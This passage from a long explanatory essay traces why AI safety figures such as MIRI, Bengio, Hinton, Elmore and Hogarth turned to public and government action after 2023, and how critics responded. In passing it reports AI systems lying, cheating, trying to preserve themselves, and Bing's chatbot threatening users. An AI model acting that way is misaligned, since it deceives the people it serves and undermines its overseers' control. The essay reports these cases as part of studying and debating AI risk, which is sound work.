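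Two months earlier, a reporter had raised the same question by quoting Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and The Independent reported that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and several others in the briefing room chuckled. In the week after the statement was published, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised it, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that the White House's attitude to extinction risk had changed rapidly. It cited a new federal research plan that called for work on the existential risk from AGI.

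Officials seem to have become more serious that spring, but the statement can hardly be the reason. Government agencies take months to write a research plan, so they must have drafted that passage before the statement appeared. Kirby announced nothing new, but mentioned a White House meeting with the heads of technology companies held earlier in May.

The order of events is clearer still in Britain, where the government had put existential risk in writing before the statement appeared. Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before publication. According to the UK Government's account, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Effective altruists shared the phrase the next day in *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023).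 One of them pointed out that the words came from the government's text and not from Sunak himself.

The statement's influence is much easier to see in what Sunak said afterwards. At London Tech Week in June, with Hassabis beside him, he was asked whether AI posed an existential risk. He was still cautious, and according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, he talked first about jobs and misuse. He then mentioned dangers that some people would call existential and others would put "alongside things like pandemics or nuclear war", which is almost word for word the comparison in the statement. On 26 October he quoted the statement itself in a speech at the Royal Society and attributed it to "hundreds of the world's leading AI experts". Effective altruists circulated the speech as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*.

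The statement gave Sunak, as prime minister, respectable people to quote so that he could talk about human extinction without sounding foolish. It is unclear whether he would have acted differently without it, because he was already talking to the companies and had wanted Britain to lead on regulating AI. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger himself worked for the British government for six months, helping to set up its AI Safety Institute, a state body for studying the most advanced AI, and left in early 2024.

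The public attention did not last. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described 2023 as a time when everyone in AI wanted to talk about existential risk. People then started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about it ending the world.

### Did company leaders sign for their own benefit?

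Many readers were suspicious that people racing to build AI were warning that it might kill everyone. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz complained that the organisers' funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be connected to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that Facebook and other social media companies had also asked for regulation and then had a say when the laws were written. The newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that apocalyptic warnings were good marketing for someone in Altman's position.

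Effective altruists replied that most of the signers were academics, who had no product to sell, but one conceded that professors could have selfish reasons too. A professor who signs a statement about extinction can feel responsible without having to change anything about the more ordinary harms their own work contributes to.

Krueger told the Canadian committee that the theory of a "corporate PR stunt" was "demonstrably false", because people had worried about extinction for decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That history disproves the idea that the companies invented the worry, but it does not show why their leaders signed the statement in May 2023. Krueger allowed that they might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mainly desperate. In his view, they could see themselves getting close to something that scared them and wanted somebody to stop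 the race, though they did not believe anyone could.

There is good evidence that Amodei was sincere. He was discussing how to rally people behind AI safety with Yudkowsky in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. But people who believe in a danger can also prefer the remedies that suit them. In the weeks before the statement, Altman had called for an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy and had supported licences for the makers of the largest models. One effective altruist quoted a newspaper column which pointed out that a dominant company can afford heavy regulation, while the same rules may put a new competitor out of business. OpenAI was also less keen on rules it had not proposed. Max Tegmark reminded the Canadian committee that the company had threatened to leave the European Union if the AI Act passed, and had then stayed.

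The suspicion about regulation is therefore more convincing than the one about marketing, and it is a reason to look closely at any rule an AI company recommends. But it has no bearing on whether AI could cause extinction, and Hinton, who had just resigned from Google, had no obvious stake in how governments licensed its rivals.

### Did it draw attention away from present harms?

Emily Bender, the linguist who had attacked the pause letter, wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI and "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was more worried that AI would quietly damage society, as social media had, and feared a moral panic that would lead to bad policy. *Existential Risk?*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for the scientists who had signed but called for a conversation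 about realistic risks. Lajoie and Sridhar's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also opposed the focus on extinction. Both writers belong to Mila, the Montreal institute where Krueger now works, so even close colleagues of the signers disagreed with them.

Hendrycks answered that society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI while it prepared for worse ones. He compared the signers to the nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb, and stressed that nobody was claiming that GPT-4 posed a risk of extinction. A week later his organisation endorsed several proposals from critics who focused on present harms. One would make developers legally liable for damage their systems do, such as infringing copyright or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Another would ensure that people can override an AI system's decisions.

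As with the pause letter, the critics mainly objected that politicians and journalists have limited attention, which the statement would draw away from other harms. Sunak's October speech is a small test of that objection. Before he quoted the statement, he warned about chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and he called losing control of AI the most unlikely of the dangers. The extinction warning had clearly not displaced misuse from his concerns, but he did not mention bias or discrimination in that passage, which were among the harms the critics cared about most.

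### Did signing commit anyone to anything?

Meyer suspected that the statement appealed to Altman and Amodei largely because it lacked detail, so they could sign without limiting what their companies did next. It committed them to nothing. The companies kept building more powerful models, as they had after the pause letter, though the statement, unlike the letter, had not asked them to pause. Hendrycks had hoped it would inspire "additional thought" on policies, which left the harder work of devising them to others.

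The lack of a demand also allowed those executives to sign, and their signatures have since helped people who do make demands. At the Canadian hearing, almost three years after the statement was published, Luc Thériault, a member of parliament, quoted the observation that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed a warning about extinction. He asked what he should make of companies that issue such warnings and carry on. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied that the companies were trapped in a race that only governments could end.

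Aguirre's institute has since tried to combine the two designs. It published another short statement for experts and public figures to sign, but this one calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely.

### What Krueger asks for now

Krueger has since gone well beyond the one-sentence statement, which made no demand. He told the committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody intervened. He called for immediate action to slow or pause AI development internationally, and wanted every country to make this its first priority in foreign policy. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) introduces him as the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit meant to help society confront the risks of AI. According to Mattila, he considers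 human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

He is a machine-learning professor, but he has little faith that technical research will make AI safe. He told the committee that alignment, safety testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside an AI system) were all inadequate. Existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and he did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. He also discussed why research alone will not save humanity when he appeared on the podcast For Humanity to talk about his nonprofit.

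Krueger's most concrete proposal is to stop making advanced AI chips and to get rid of the existing ones and the factories that produce them. Other witnesses wanted less. Aguirre suggested building controls into the chips so that inspectors could verify how people use them and shut them down remotely. Tegmark asked only that companies prove their products safe before selling them, as drug makers must, and said he was not asking for a pause on AI. Krueger thought technical checks would be more complicated than getting rid of the chips and easier to defeat, and that there was no time to look for a perfect solution.

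A ban on chips would avoid some of the pause letter's problems. Nobody would have to define what counts as more powerful than GPT-4, and inspectors can find a chip factory much more easily than a training run. Aguirre told the committee that essentially one company makes the chips, with machines from one other company, so a few governments could cut off the supply. But a ban would also cut off chips for the medical and scientific AI that Aguirre and Tegmark praised at the same hearing, and the United States and China would both have to agree to it. Krueger accepted that there might be ways to stop the race with fewer drawbacks, but he thought a ban would be worth it if nobody found them.

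## Why did members say they changed their minds?

David Krueger, who had the idea for the extinction-risk statement, had worried about AI for a decade before he found many colleagues willing to say so with him. Others who turned to public warning or to governments in 2023 often gave one or more of four reasons. Some had lost hope that researchers would solve alignment in time, while others had become more hopeful that the public and politicians would listen. Some now expected AGI much sooner, and some did not trust AI companies to make such large decisions for everyone else.

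### MIRI puts policy and communication above research

MIRI's strategy update of January 2024 is the fullest account by an organisation. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, wrote that MIRI had changed strategy during 2023 and now had three aims. The policy aim was an agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. The communication aim was to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy work. The third aim was to continue MIRI's research, but Bourgon expected policy and communication to take priority. MIRI had announced in 2013 that it would do only research.

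Harlan Stewart said MIRI changed its approach because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. He joined MIRI's communications team after the change.

MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic before ChatGPT's release, and had largely given up on their main research programme by the end of 2020. In 2023 they began to have some hope that public and government action could help.

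An invented example shows why MIRI may have needed both reasons to change course. Suppose its leaders had given research a 5% chance of preventing catastrophe and politics a 1% chance. Research would still have the better chance if it fell to 2% and politics stayed at 1%, or if politics rose to 3% and research stayed at 5%. Politics would have the better chance only if both changed. A MIRI employee who answered readers' comments on the update reasoned similarly, saying they would be "much less gung-ho" about government intervention if they didn't think alignment would come too late.

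MIRI's Bourgon thought alignment research was unlikely to succeed unless policy first gave it more time. MIRI therefore did not quite see research and politics as rivals, as they are in the example.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments would not agree to a halt, he wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. He also thought early policy work might prove useful after a major AI disaster that humanity survived, when politicians would be more alarmed and would need existing work to build on.

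### The events that MIRI named

Bourgon said ChatGPT's release helped shift the Overton window "in a lot of groups". He was more specific when he listed the developments that had changed MIRI's mind.

One reason was the strength of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which impressed some of the staff more than they had expected. They took this as bad news, because it suggested that developers might reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. Another reason was the response to MIRI's own warnings. Yudkowsky had given an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and his article in *TIME* was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. Bourgon had expected the public and policymakers to be less receptive, but found their responses "pretty reasonable".

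Bourgon also saw a wider change, including among machine-learning researchers. He thought public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had been pivotal, and mentioned the extinction-risk statement alongside them. Stewart lists him among the sixteen guests at a US Senate forum in December on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted that much interest at the start of the year.

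All this is good evidence that people were paying attention, but much weaker evidence about whether governments would stop anything. The senators who invited MIRI to a forum on doomsday scenarios thought the subject deserved some of their time, but no government had proposed the halt that MIRI wanted.

Timelines played a smaller part. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. Bourgon gave no earlier figure for comparison, but he wrote that MIRI already had short timelines before the new models came out. GPT-4 made the organisation's outlook somewhat worse.

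Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had given up on their own research programme and now believed that people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They wanted researchers to enhance human minds first, perhaps by "uploading" them (running a copy of a mind on a computer), and to leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Wei Dai had proposed something similar years earlier, as an alternative to MIRI's plan.

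### A dissent in a footnote

MIRI also published an objection from Lisa Thiergart, who manages its research. She accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but she thought its main strength in the medium to long term was research, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work.

Thiergart also disagreed with MIRI about whom to persuade. MIRI planned to address a broad public, often with philosophical arguments. She thought governments' scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, ideally based on experiments, for why AI was dangerous. She expected more from influencing the companies and building agreement among researchers than from any substantial regulation in the following one to three years. One of her priorities was to work out how regulators could measure safety correctly, since a safety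 standard is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it.

MIRI took up part of this by starting a team for technical work on AI governance. Thiergart and her colleague Peter Barnett were its first members, and MIRI planned for it to have five to eight people by the end of 2024. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety policies, design alternatives, and advise bodies such as the European Union, the United Nations and NIST, the American standards agency. Thiergart therefore agreed with her colleagues about trying to influence governments, but she wanted to do it with research.

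### Bengio expects human-level AI within 20 years

Yoshua Bengio had spent his career making AI more capable, and he first had to be convinced that the danger was near. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, had believed in the danger for two decades and slowly lost hope of a technical solution.

Bengio knew the arguments for worrying about superhuman AI well before ChatGPT. He recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of such systems and understood its reasoning. But he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that society would benefit enormously from AI long before then. He was glad that somebody was studying AI safety, and continued his own work. He also worked on governance. He helped start a declaration on responsible AI in Montreal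 in 2017 and 2018, and led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022. His concerns then were discrimination and autonomous weapons.

When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The best systems had mostly mastered language, which he had not expected, and they could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had achieved this with more computing power and more or better data, without a fundamentally new design.

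He also had a reason that outsiders could not check. For over two years he had been developing a method of training large neural networks that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. Given how good existing systems already were, he thought human-level AI could be close if the method worked. He changed his estimate of when it would arrive from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

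He began to read more about AI safety only then, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also saw that people could cheaply retrain a harmless-looking chatbot for malicious purposes, or turn it into an agent that acts on the internet, as hobbyists had just done with a program called AutoGPT. His worry grew through the winter and spring, and he signed the pause letter.

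Bengio's account is the best evidence that the new models changed someone's mind when argument alone had not. Russell had given him the arguments in 2019, but they didn't feel urgent to him until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 and then thought about his grandson, who was 20 months old when Bengio wrote the account.

### Hinton changes his mind about the brain

Geoffrey Hinton also concluded that AI was much closer to surpassing people than he had thought, but ChatGPT was only part of the reason. For about 50 years he had believed that making AI more like the brain would make it better. In early 2023 he decided that AI might already have a better way of learning than the brain. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views.

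Hinton described three steps in a television interview, Amanpour and Company's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). A year or two earlier, he had tried PaLM, a language model that Google announced in April 2022. His private test of whether a machine understood anything was whether it could explain why a joke was funny, and he was shocked that PaLM could. He then compared AI systems with the human brain. Systems such as ChatGPT had about a trillion connections and the brain had roughly 100 trillion, yet the systems held thousands of times more knowledge than any one person. He thought this strongly suggested that they had a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

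The last step came a couple of months before the interview and concerned how machines share what they learn. A developer can run the same model on 10,000 computers and give each copy different data. Because the copies have the same connections, each can pass on what it has learned by sending the others the changes to its connection strengths. Hinton put the speed of this sharing at trillions of bits a second. People have to put what they know into sentences, which he thought carry only hundreds of bits a second, and the listener must then work out what to learn from them.

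This argument explains why AI might go far beyond people once it reaches their level, and Bengio borrowed it to make that point. It is less useful for estimating when AI will reach that level. Hinton himself was careful about prediction, which he compared to looking into fog.

Two years later, an interviewer asked Hinton when his view of the danger had changed. He answered that things changed for the general population when ChatGPT came out, and for him when he understood the advantages of digital intelligence (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He admitted that he had been slow, since other people had recognised the risk 20 years earlier.

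Hinton did not support the same remedies as Bengio or MIRI after he changed his mind. He refused to sign the pause letter because he thought its request was "completely unrealistic", though perhaps a sensible way to get media attention. He thought AI was too useful in medicine and elsewhere for anyone to stop it. At a conference that May, he said that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it while companies and countries competed, as Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

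He wanted far more technical work instead. He estimated that 99% of the money went into developing AI and 1% into studying its dangers, and he thought the split should be closer to half and half. He thought governments would have to deal with faked videos and images, but he told Amanpour and Company that controlling a superintelligence would mainly be a job for the companies' own researchers, who could run many small experiments as they built it. Although his warnings did much to encourage MIRI's turn to politics, he still put much of his own hope in research.

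### Elmore sees a public that would listen

Holly Elmore had not worked on AI safety before 2023. She had trained as an evolutionary biologist, worked at a think tank and been involved in animal welfare all her life. That year she began organising protests for an indefinite worldwide pause on frontier AI, and later founded the campaign group PauseAI US.

She argued that the AI safety community had used only the "inside game" of working within companies and governments to change them, and had neglected the "outside game" of putting public pressure on them. She did not think this had been foolish, because the inside game was the only approach with any chance of working while most people still dismissed AI risk as science fiction. It also suited people with technical skills and tastes. After the release of ChatGPT and other new systems, AI risk became an acceptable subject for public debate,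 and polls showed that large majorities were worried about it. She saw a huge opportunity because hardly anyone was trying to organise those people.

"Only" is a little too strong, because Rob Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube since 2017 and Yudkowsky had just appeared in *TIME*. But neither had asked the public to do anything in particular before 2023.

Elmore took her approach from animal welfare, where moderate and radical groups help each other. The Humane League, a charity that persuades food companies to treat animals better, also holds protests, and more radical activists film inside factory farms at night. A company that fears the radicals has more reason to make a deal with the moderates. She thought organisations that test AI models would likewise worry less about losing access to them if the public demanded tests.

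She also thought, as Katja Grace had argued, that regulation could help even if it was slow and clumsy. American federal agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment for a large project. A delay of a few years, normally a complaint about regulation, would help a great deal if AGI may be five years away.

In her view, campaigners would not need to write the policies, because their job is to show what people want and why. "Pause AI" suited this well because it was short and hard to misread. Someone who half understands "align AI" may take it as encouragement to build more AI. A demand for a pause would also put the burden of proof on the companies, as the pause letter was meant to do.

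Elmore's motivation was also partly personal, as she told Rob Miles in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which the LessWrong user jacobjacob published in 2023. She had long been puzzled that people who expected AI to kill everyone were not protesting in the streets. She knew little about machine learning, so she assumed they knew something she did not, and she later regretted deferring to them for so long. Her training in biology made her doubt that a technical solution would come in time. She said that in biology the same procedure can fail 60 times in the same way and then suddenly work.

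Two events in the spring of 2023 moved her to act. The first was seeing the polls that followed the pause letter, which made her cry about AI safety for the first time because they meant that "we're not alone". The second was the reaction to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. She was dismayed by how badly people she respected argued against taking a political direction. She did not feel especially qualified to organise protests, but nobody better qualified was willing to.

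### Miles agrees, but doesn't want to do it

Rob Miles had believed in the danger from AI for years. He saw the same opportunity as Elmore but did not change his approach, though he did go to a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. His sign read "Careful Now" because he could think of little else that he fully believed and that would fit on a sign.

By the end of the dialogue he was convinced that a pause would be better than no pause. He was not convinced that campaigning for one would make the world better. Politics seemed to him so chaotic that he could hardly tell whether a given action would help or do harm, and it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy that he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse. (One of Elmore's fellow organisers had the opposite view: he was surer that campaigning for a pause was good than that a pause was.)

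Miles also disliked the style of activism. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a clean room, where a speck of dust can ruin the work, and compared political argument to mud wrestling. He feared that people who simplify to win an argument end up believing the simplified version. Elmore replied that she cared about the truth as well, and that a slogan can be less specific without being false.

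He guessed that technical people learn to distrust politics from group projects at school. A student can either get everyone else to do their share or do the whole project alone, which is often easier. Clever students may conclude that technical problems are easier than political ones. But teachers set projects that students can finish, and alignment may not be solvable.

Miles ended by saying he was coming round to the idea that his community's reluctance to campaign was itself irrational, though he was "not completely sold". He still did not want to campaign himself, but he wanted somebody to. He may well be more typical of the community than the people who wrote about changing their minds.

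### Did people lose trust in AI companies?

In explaining his change of mind, Ian Hogarth put more emphasis on the AI companies than MIRI, Bengio or Hinton did. Hogarth is a British investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, including Anthropic, and co-wrote a widely read annual report on the state of AI. In April 2023 he published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*.

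Hogarth described a dinner party in London that February as his turning point. A small group of experts discussed ChatGPT, DeepMind's model Gato and the billions of dollars being invested in the field. Hogarth asked one researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," he replied. Hogarth asked whether the researcher shouldn't be warning people, and thought the man was struggling with the responsibility but had let the pace of events carry him along. At home Hogarth thought of his four-year-old, and his shock gradually turned to anger that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. He had been concerned for several years, but now he felt "deep fear".

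Hogarth knew many of the companies' leaders and believed they sincerely expected AGI to benefit humanity. He thought they would welcome governments stepping in, since many had told him in private that they had no way to slow down together. But he distrusted the situation they were in. In 2021, about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's worked on alignment, and fewer than 100 researchers did so across the main companies. Hogarth had also found it hard to interest other investors in alignment, because venture capital rewards whoever builds more capable AI.

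He saw signing the pause letter as a first step towards slowing the race. He also said he could no longer invest in companies that contributed to it, though he would keep funding alignment and safety start-ups. But he was not hopeful. Al-Sibai's *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God* quotes him predicting that it would probably take "a major misuse event — a catastrophe" to wake up the public and governments.

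Elmore's distrust went further. She thought the community had grown too friendly with AI companies, partly because so many members worked for them or hoped to. The community had helped the companies in return for influence, but she did not expect it to get any because the companies did not need it much. She also thought that members who worked at AI companies confused the public, because most people would not expect someone to help build a technology they considered deadly.

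Some members changed their minds for reasons other than lost trust in the AI companies. Hinton considered Google very responsible, and thought he could praise it more credibly now that it no longer paid him. He complained that everybody wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things, which he said was "more or less the opposite of the truth". Bourgon did not mention lost trust among the developments that had changed MIRI's mind, and Yudkowsky had never trusted the companies much.

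This reason applied to some members, but far from all. It mattered most to Elmore, who had never depended on the companies. Hogarth and Hinton, who knew the companies from the inside, mostly blamed competition.

### Who changed, and what had changed them?

Members started from different positions. Researchers at MIRI moved from technical alignment work to politics, as Dan Hendrycks had begun to do in 2022, before ChatGPT. Bengio and Hinton were technical researchers who also changed course, but they had never relied on alignment research to prevent a catastrophe, and until recently they had hardly worried about one. Others, such as Krueger, Grace and Max Tegmark, were already convinced of the danger and found more people willing to listen in 2023. Hogarth was already partly convinced and became much more afraid. Elmore was new to the field and joined because there was now work for a campaigner.

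MIRI had lost most of its hope for alignment before ChatGPT's launch, and the people most surprised by the new models themselves were AI researchers from outside the community. This casts doubt on the popular story that ChatGPT persuaded alignment researchers to give up on alignment.

The table shows the events that people named when they explained their own change of mind.

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | The open letters | Other events |
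|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Helped to open up public debate | Stronger than some staff expected | The extinction-risk statement showed that opinion had shifted | Reactions to Yudkowsky's warnings; statements by Hinton and Bengio; the Senate forum |
| Bengio | Impressed him within a month or two | Showed clear progress in reasoning | Signed the pause letter after changing his mind | His own research on reasoning |
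| Hinton | An example of how much a small network can know | Not a turning point | Refused to sign the pause letter | PaLM explaining jokes; the speed at which AI systems share knowledge |
| Hogarth | A topic at the February dinner | Cited as evidence of danger | Signed the pause letter after changing his mind | A researcher's remark that AGI was possible "from now onwards" |
| Elmore | Made AI risk a subject people could discuss | Not named | Polls after the pause letter gave her hope | Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, and the reaction to it |

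All five mentioned ChatGPT, but its role in their accounts differed. Bengio and, to a lesser extent, Hinton treated it as evidence about AI, while MIRI and Elmore treated it mainly as evidence about other people. None of the five named Bing's chatbot, even though it had threatened users.

The letters, too, both reflected changes of mind and encouraged others. Bengio and Hogarth signed the pause letter because they had already changed their minds. Polls about that letter then encouraged Elmore, and Bengio's and Hinton's warnings encouraged MIRI. ChatGPT therefore affected the community partly indirectly, through a few famous scientists and the public's reaction to them. This also means that the five accounts are not independent of one another.

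### Accounts written after the event

These five accounts can show which reasons people had, but not how common each reason was, because people who publicly explain why they changed their minds are not a representative sample of the community. Someone who read about ChatGPT in December 2022 and went back to their alignment research had no reason to write about it. We know what Miles thought only because jacobjacob invited him to discuss protests with someone who organised them.

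Several of the speakers also needed money or staff for their next work. Elmore was raising money for her salary when she argued that public campaigning was neglected. MIRI was hiring for its communications team and, according to Stewart, considering its first fundraiser since 2019, so it had an interest in believing that its communications had gone well. This does not make either of them dishonest, and Bourgon called MIRI's success "moderate" and its prospects bleak, which was unlikely to help it raise money.

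Memory and journalism also simplify these accounts. Bengio wrote his essay partly to correct a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, words he had never used. He had said only that the situation was emotionally challenging for people like him. In the essay, he describes first looking for ChatGPT's mistakes and growing worried over several months. *TIME*, which interviewed him in the same month, wrote that he had a "visceral" reaction upon encountering ChatGPT, and then needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust. The two accounts are compatible, but the magazine's suggests a much more sudden change. Hinton's account has been more consistent, since he gave the same main reason in 2023 and 2025.

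Bengio warned that his thinking was probably still biased, and that people on both sides should be suspicious of their own certainty. He had found it hard to accept that his work might be harmful, because people want to see themselves as good. The same wish can make it hard for someone who has publicly changed sides to change back.

In June 2025 Bengio nevertheless changed direction again and founded LawZero, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he was responding to evidence of AI systems lying, cheating and trying to preserve themselves. Its main idea is a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. Developers would train it to make honest predictions about the world, without trying to please or persuade anyone, and could then use it to check what more active AI systems were about to do.

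In January 2026, Yoshua Bengio recalled that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" in a year, and that he was confident people could build AI without hidden goals. He admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk share this view. He still wanted political safeguards, because even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands.

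## Which members thought the turn to public and government action was a mistake?

Well before Bengio returned to technical research in 2025, other members of the AI safety community argued that the community was turning away from technical work too quickly. They mostly agreed that advanced AI was dangerous. Their fullest exchange with supporters of a pause came in September 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month halt that the pause letter had requested, although many of the participants had signed the letter.

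### Ngo's two futures for the community

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, responded to the debate by describing two deliberately exaggerated futures for the community. In one, its members know more about the latest AI models than anybody else. The brightest young researchers join because they love talking about the models, much as early computer hackers sought each other out. They build things, experiment, and learn how the models behave by using them constantly. When the public eventually demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to run the new institutions.

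In the other picture, the community comes to resemble the environmental movement. It reaches more people but drives away the machine-learning researchers it most needs. (Somebody had already called a friend of Ngo's "worse than Hitler".) Members exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support, and assume that anyone who isn't depressed doesn't take the problem seriously. They oppose useful alignment research because it might also make AI more capable, just as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting regulations have many loopholes because the movement cares more about making a statement than about details.

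Ngo thought the focus on technical alignment had helped the community avoid the fate of environmentalism, and that despair was now weakening that focus. He thought it unreasonable to believe that technical progress was hopeless, because people have often underestimated how fast scientific knowledge would grow. One reader objected that alignment research was in a race with research to make AI more capable, which was easier. If so, faster scientific progress would not be reassuring. Ngo replied that nobody knows which is easier, and that great scientists had misjudged flight and nuclear energy only a few years before they were achieved. This is a good answer to anyone who is certain of failure, but it gives no reason to expect alignment to be solved first.

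Most readers who voted on Ngo's comment seemed to disagree with it. One person replied with the opposite picture, in which the technical community makes progress too slowly and draws talented people into building more capable AI, while the campaigners form broad coalitions and win national laws, as environmentalists have done. Ngo admitted he was appealing to intuition, but he thought alignment would benefit less from this kind of success than clean energy had, because money is less of an obstacle in alignment and progress is harder to measure.

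Readers also argued about whether to pay for ChatGPT. Ngo said that safety researchers who avoided the best AI tools would be like hackers who refused to use computers. His critic, who was thinking of the general public, did not think it foolish to withhold money from a company that had helped to start the race. Another reader recalled that working at Google had made them much fonder of advertising for a while, and asked Ngo to mention his employer more prominently. Ngo added a note within the hour.

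He too wanted AI to develop more slowly, thought public support for strong governance could be valuable, and did not oppose all campaigning. He asked campaigners to protect the community's habits of thought, which is compatible with most of what Holly Elmore was doing.

By 2026 Ngo had become much more critical of the technical side. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (Ngo, 2026), he argued that alignment researchers had done a great deal to advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic while believing, or saying, that they were making it safer. At all three companies, they scaled up language models and then added RLHF. One OpenAI project taught a model to look things up online, partly on the grounds that this would make it more honest, and ChatGPT reused much of the project's code. Ngo said he had joined OpenAI in large part for the prestige, and he no longer wanted to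 rally people behind the term "alignment research".

He was now more excited about the movement to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the alignment community, because the campaigners had the courage to challenge the companies. He still doubted that they could reliably tell which policies would give someone dictatorial power. He also still wanted research, but he wanted it to be more scientific and independent.

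Some readers of a companion post, *What just happened?*, defended the people Ngo criticised. One argued that Anthropic had done more good alignment work than another company in its place would have, and would probably support a pause. Another suggested that making AI more capable had been easier than aligning it, so the results did not prove anyone had chosen badly. Neither reply really answers his complaint that researchers could justify almost any work at an AI company as a contribution to safety.

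### Shah's case for advice from inside

Rohin Shah, who works on technical safety at DeepMind, had a more personal reason for staying with technical work. He appears to be the participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion who had joined an AI company largely to advise its decision-makers. He thought he was less gifted at persuasive writing than Yudkowsky and that his views were less likely to catch on, so he preferred detailed conversations with individuals and small groups.

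Shah did not say that others were wrong to address the public, and he regretted that the community had no large demands ready when public interest suddenly grew in 2023. He thought his own plan had gone well but warned that outsiders would see little evidence of it. This makes his plan hard to compare with campaigning, since outsiders can see laws and protests but usually don't see good decisions made inside DeepMind.

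Another participant defended the community's earlier choices more generally, saying that it had been tiny, that most of its technical researchers had no particular talent for talking to people, and that for 15 years voters had cared vastly more about health care and the economy. Alignment research was also short of people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that far fewer people worked on the problem than outsiders imagined and that existing research was not on track, but that the problem was solvable. If that is right, someone with Shah's skills, at least, may do more good as a researcher than as a campaigner.

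### What could researchers learn during a pause?

Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher, made the most detailed case against a pause. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) starts from the claim that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers have to see what it does, correct it and try again. She argued that a pause would interrupt this process by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

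Belrose used the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as evidence of what a pause would do. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued on LessWrong and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI said its own programme had failed. Belrose thought that much of the other theory from those years had also aged badly, and that some of it still misled people. She expected that during a pause, plausible errors would again become accepted views because nobody could test them.

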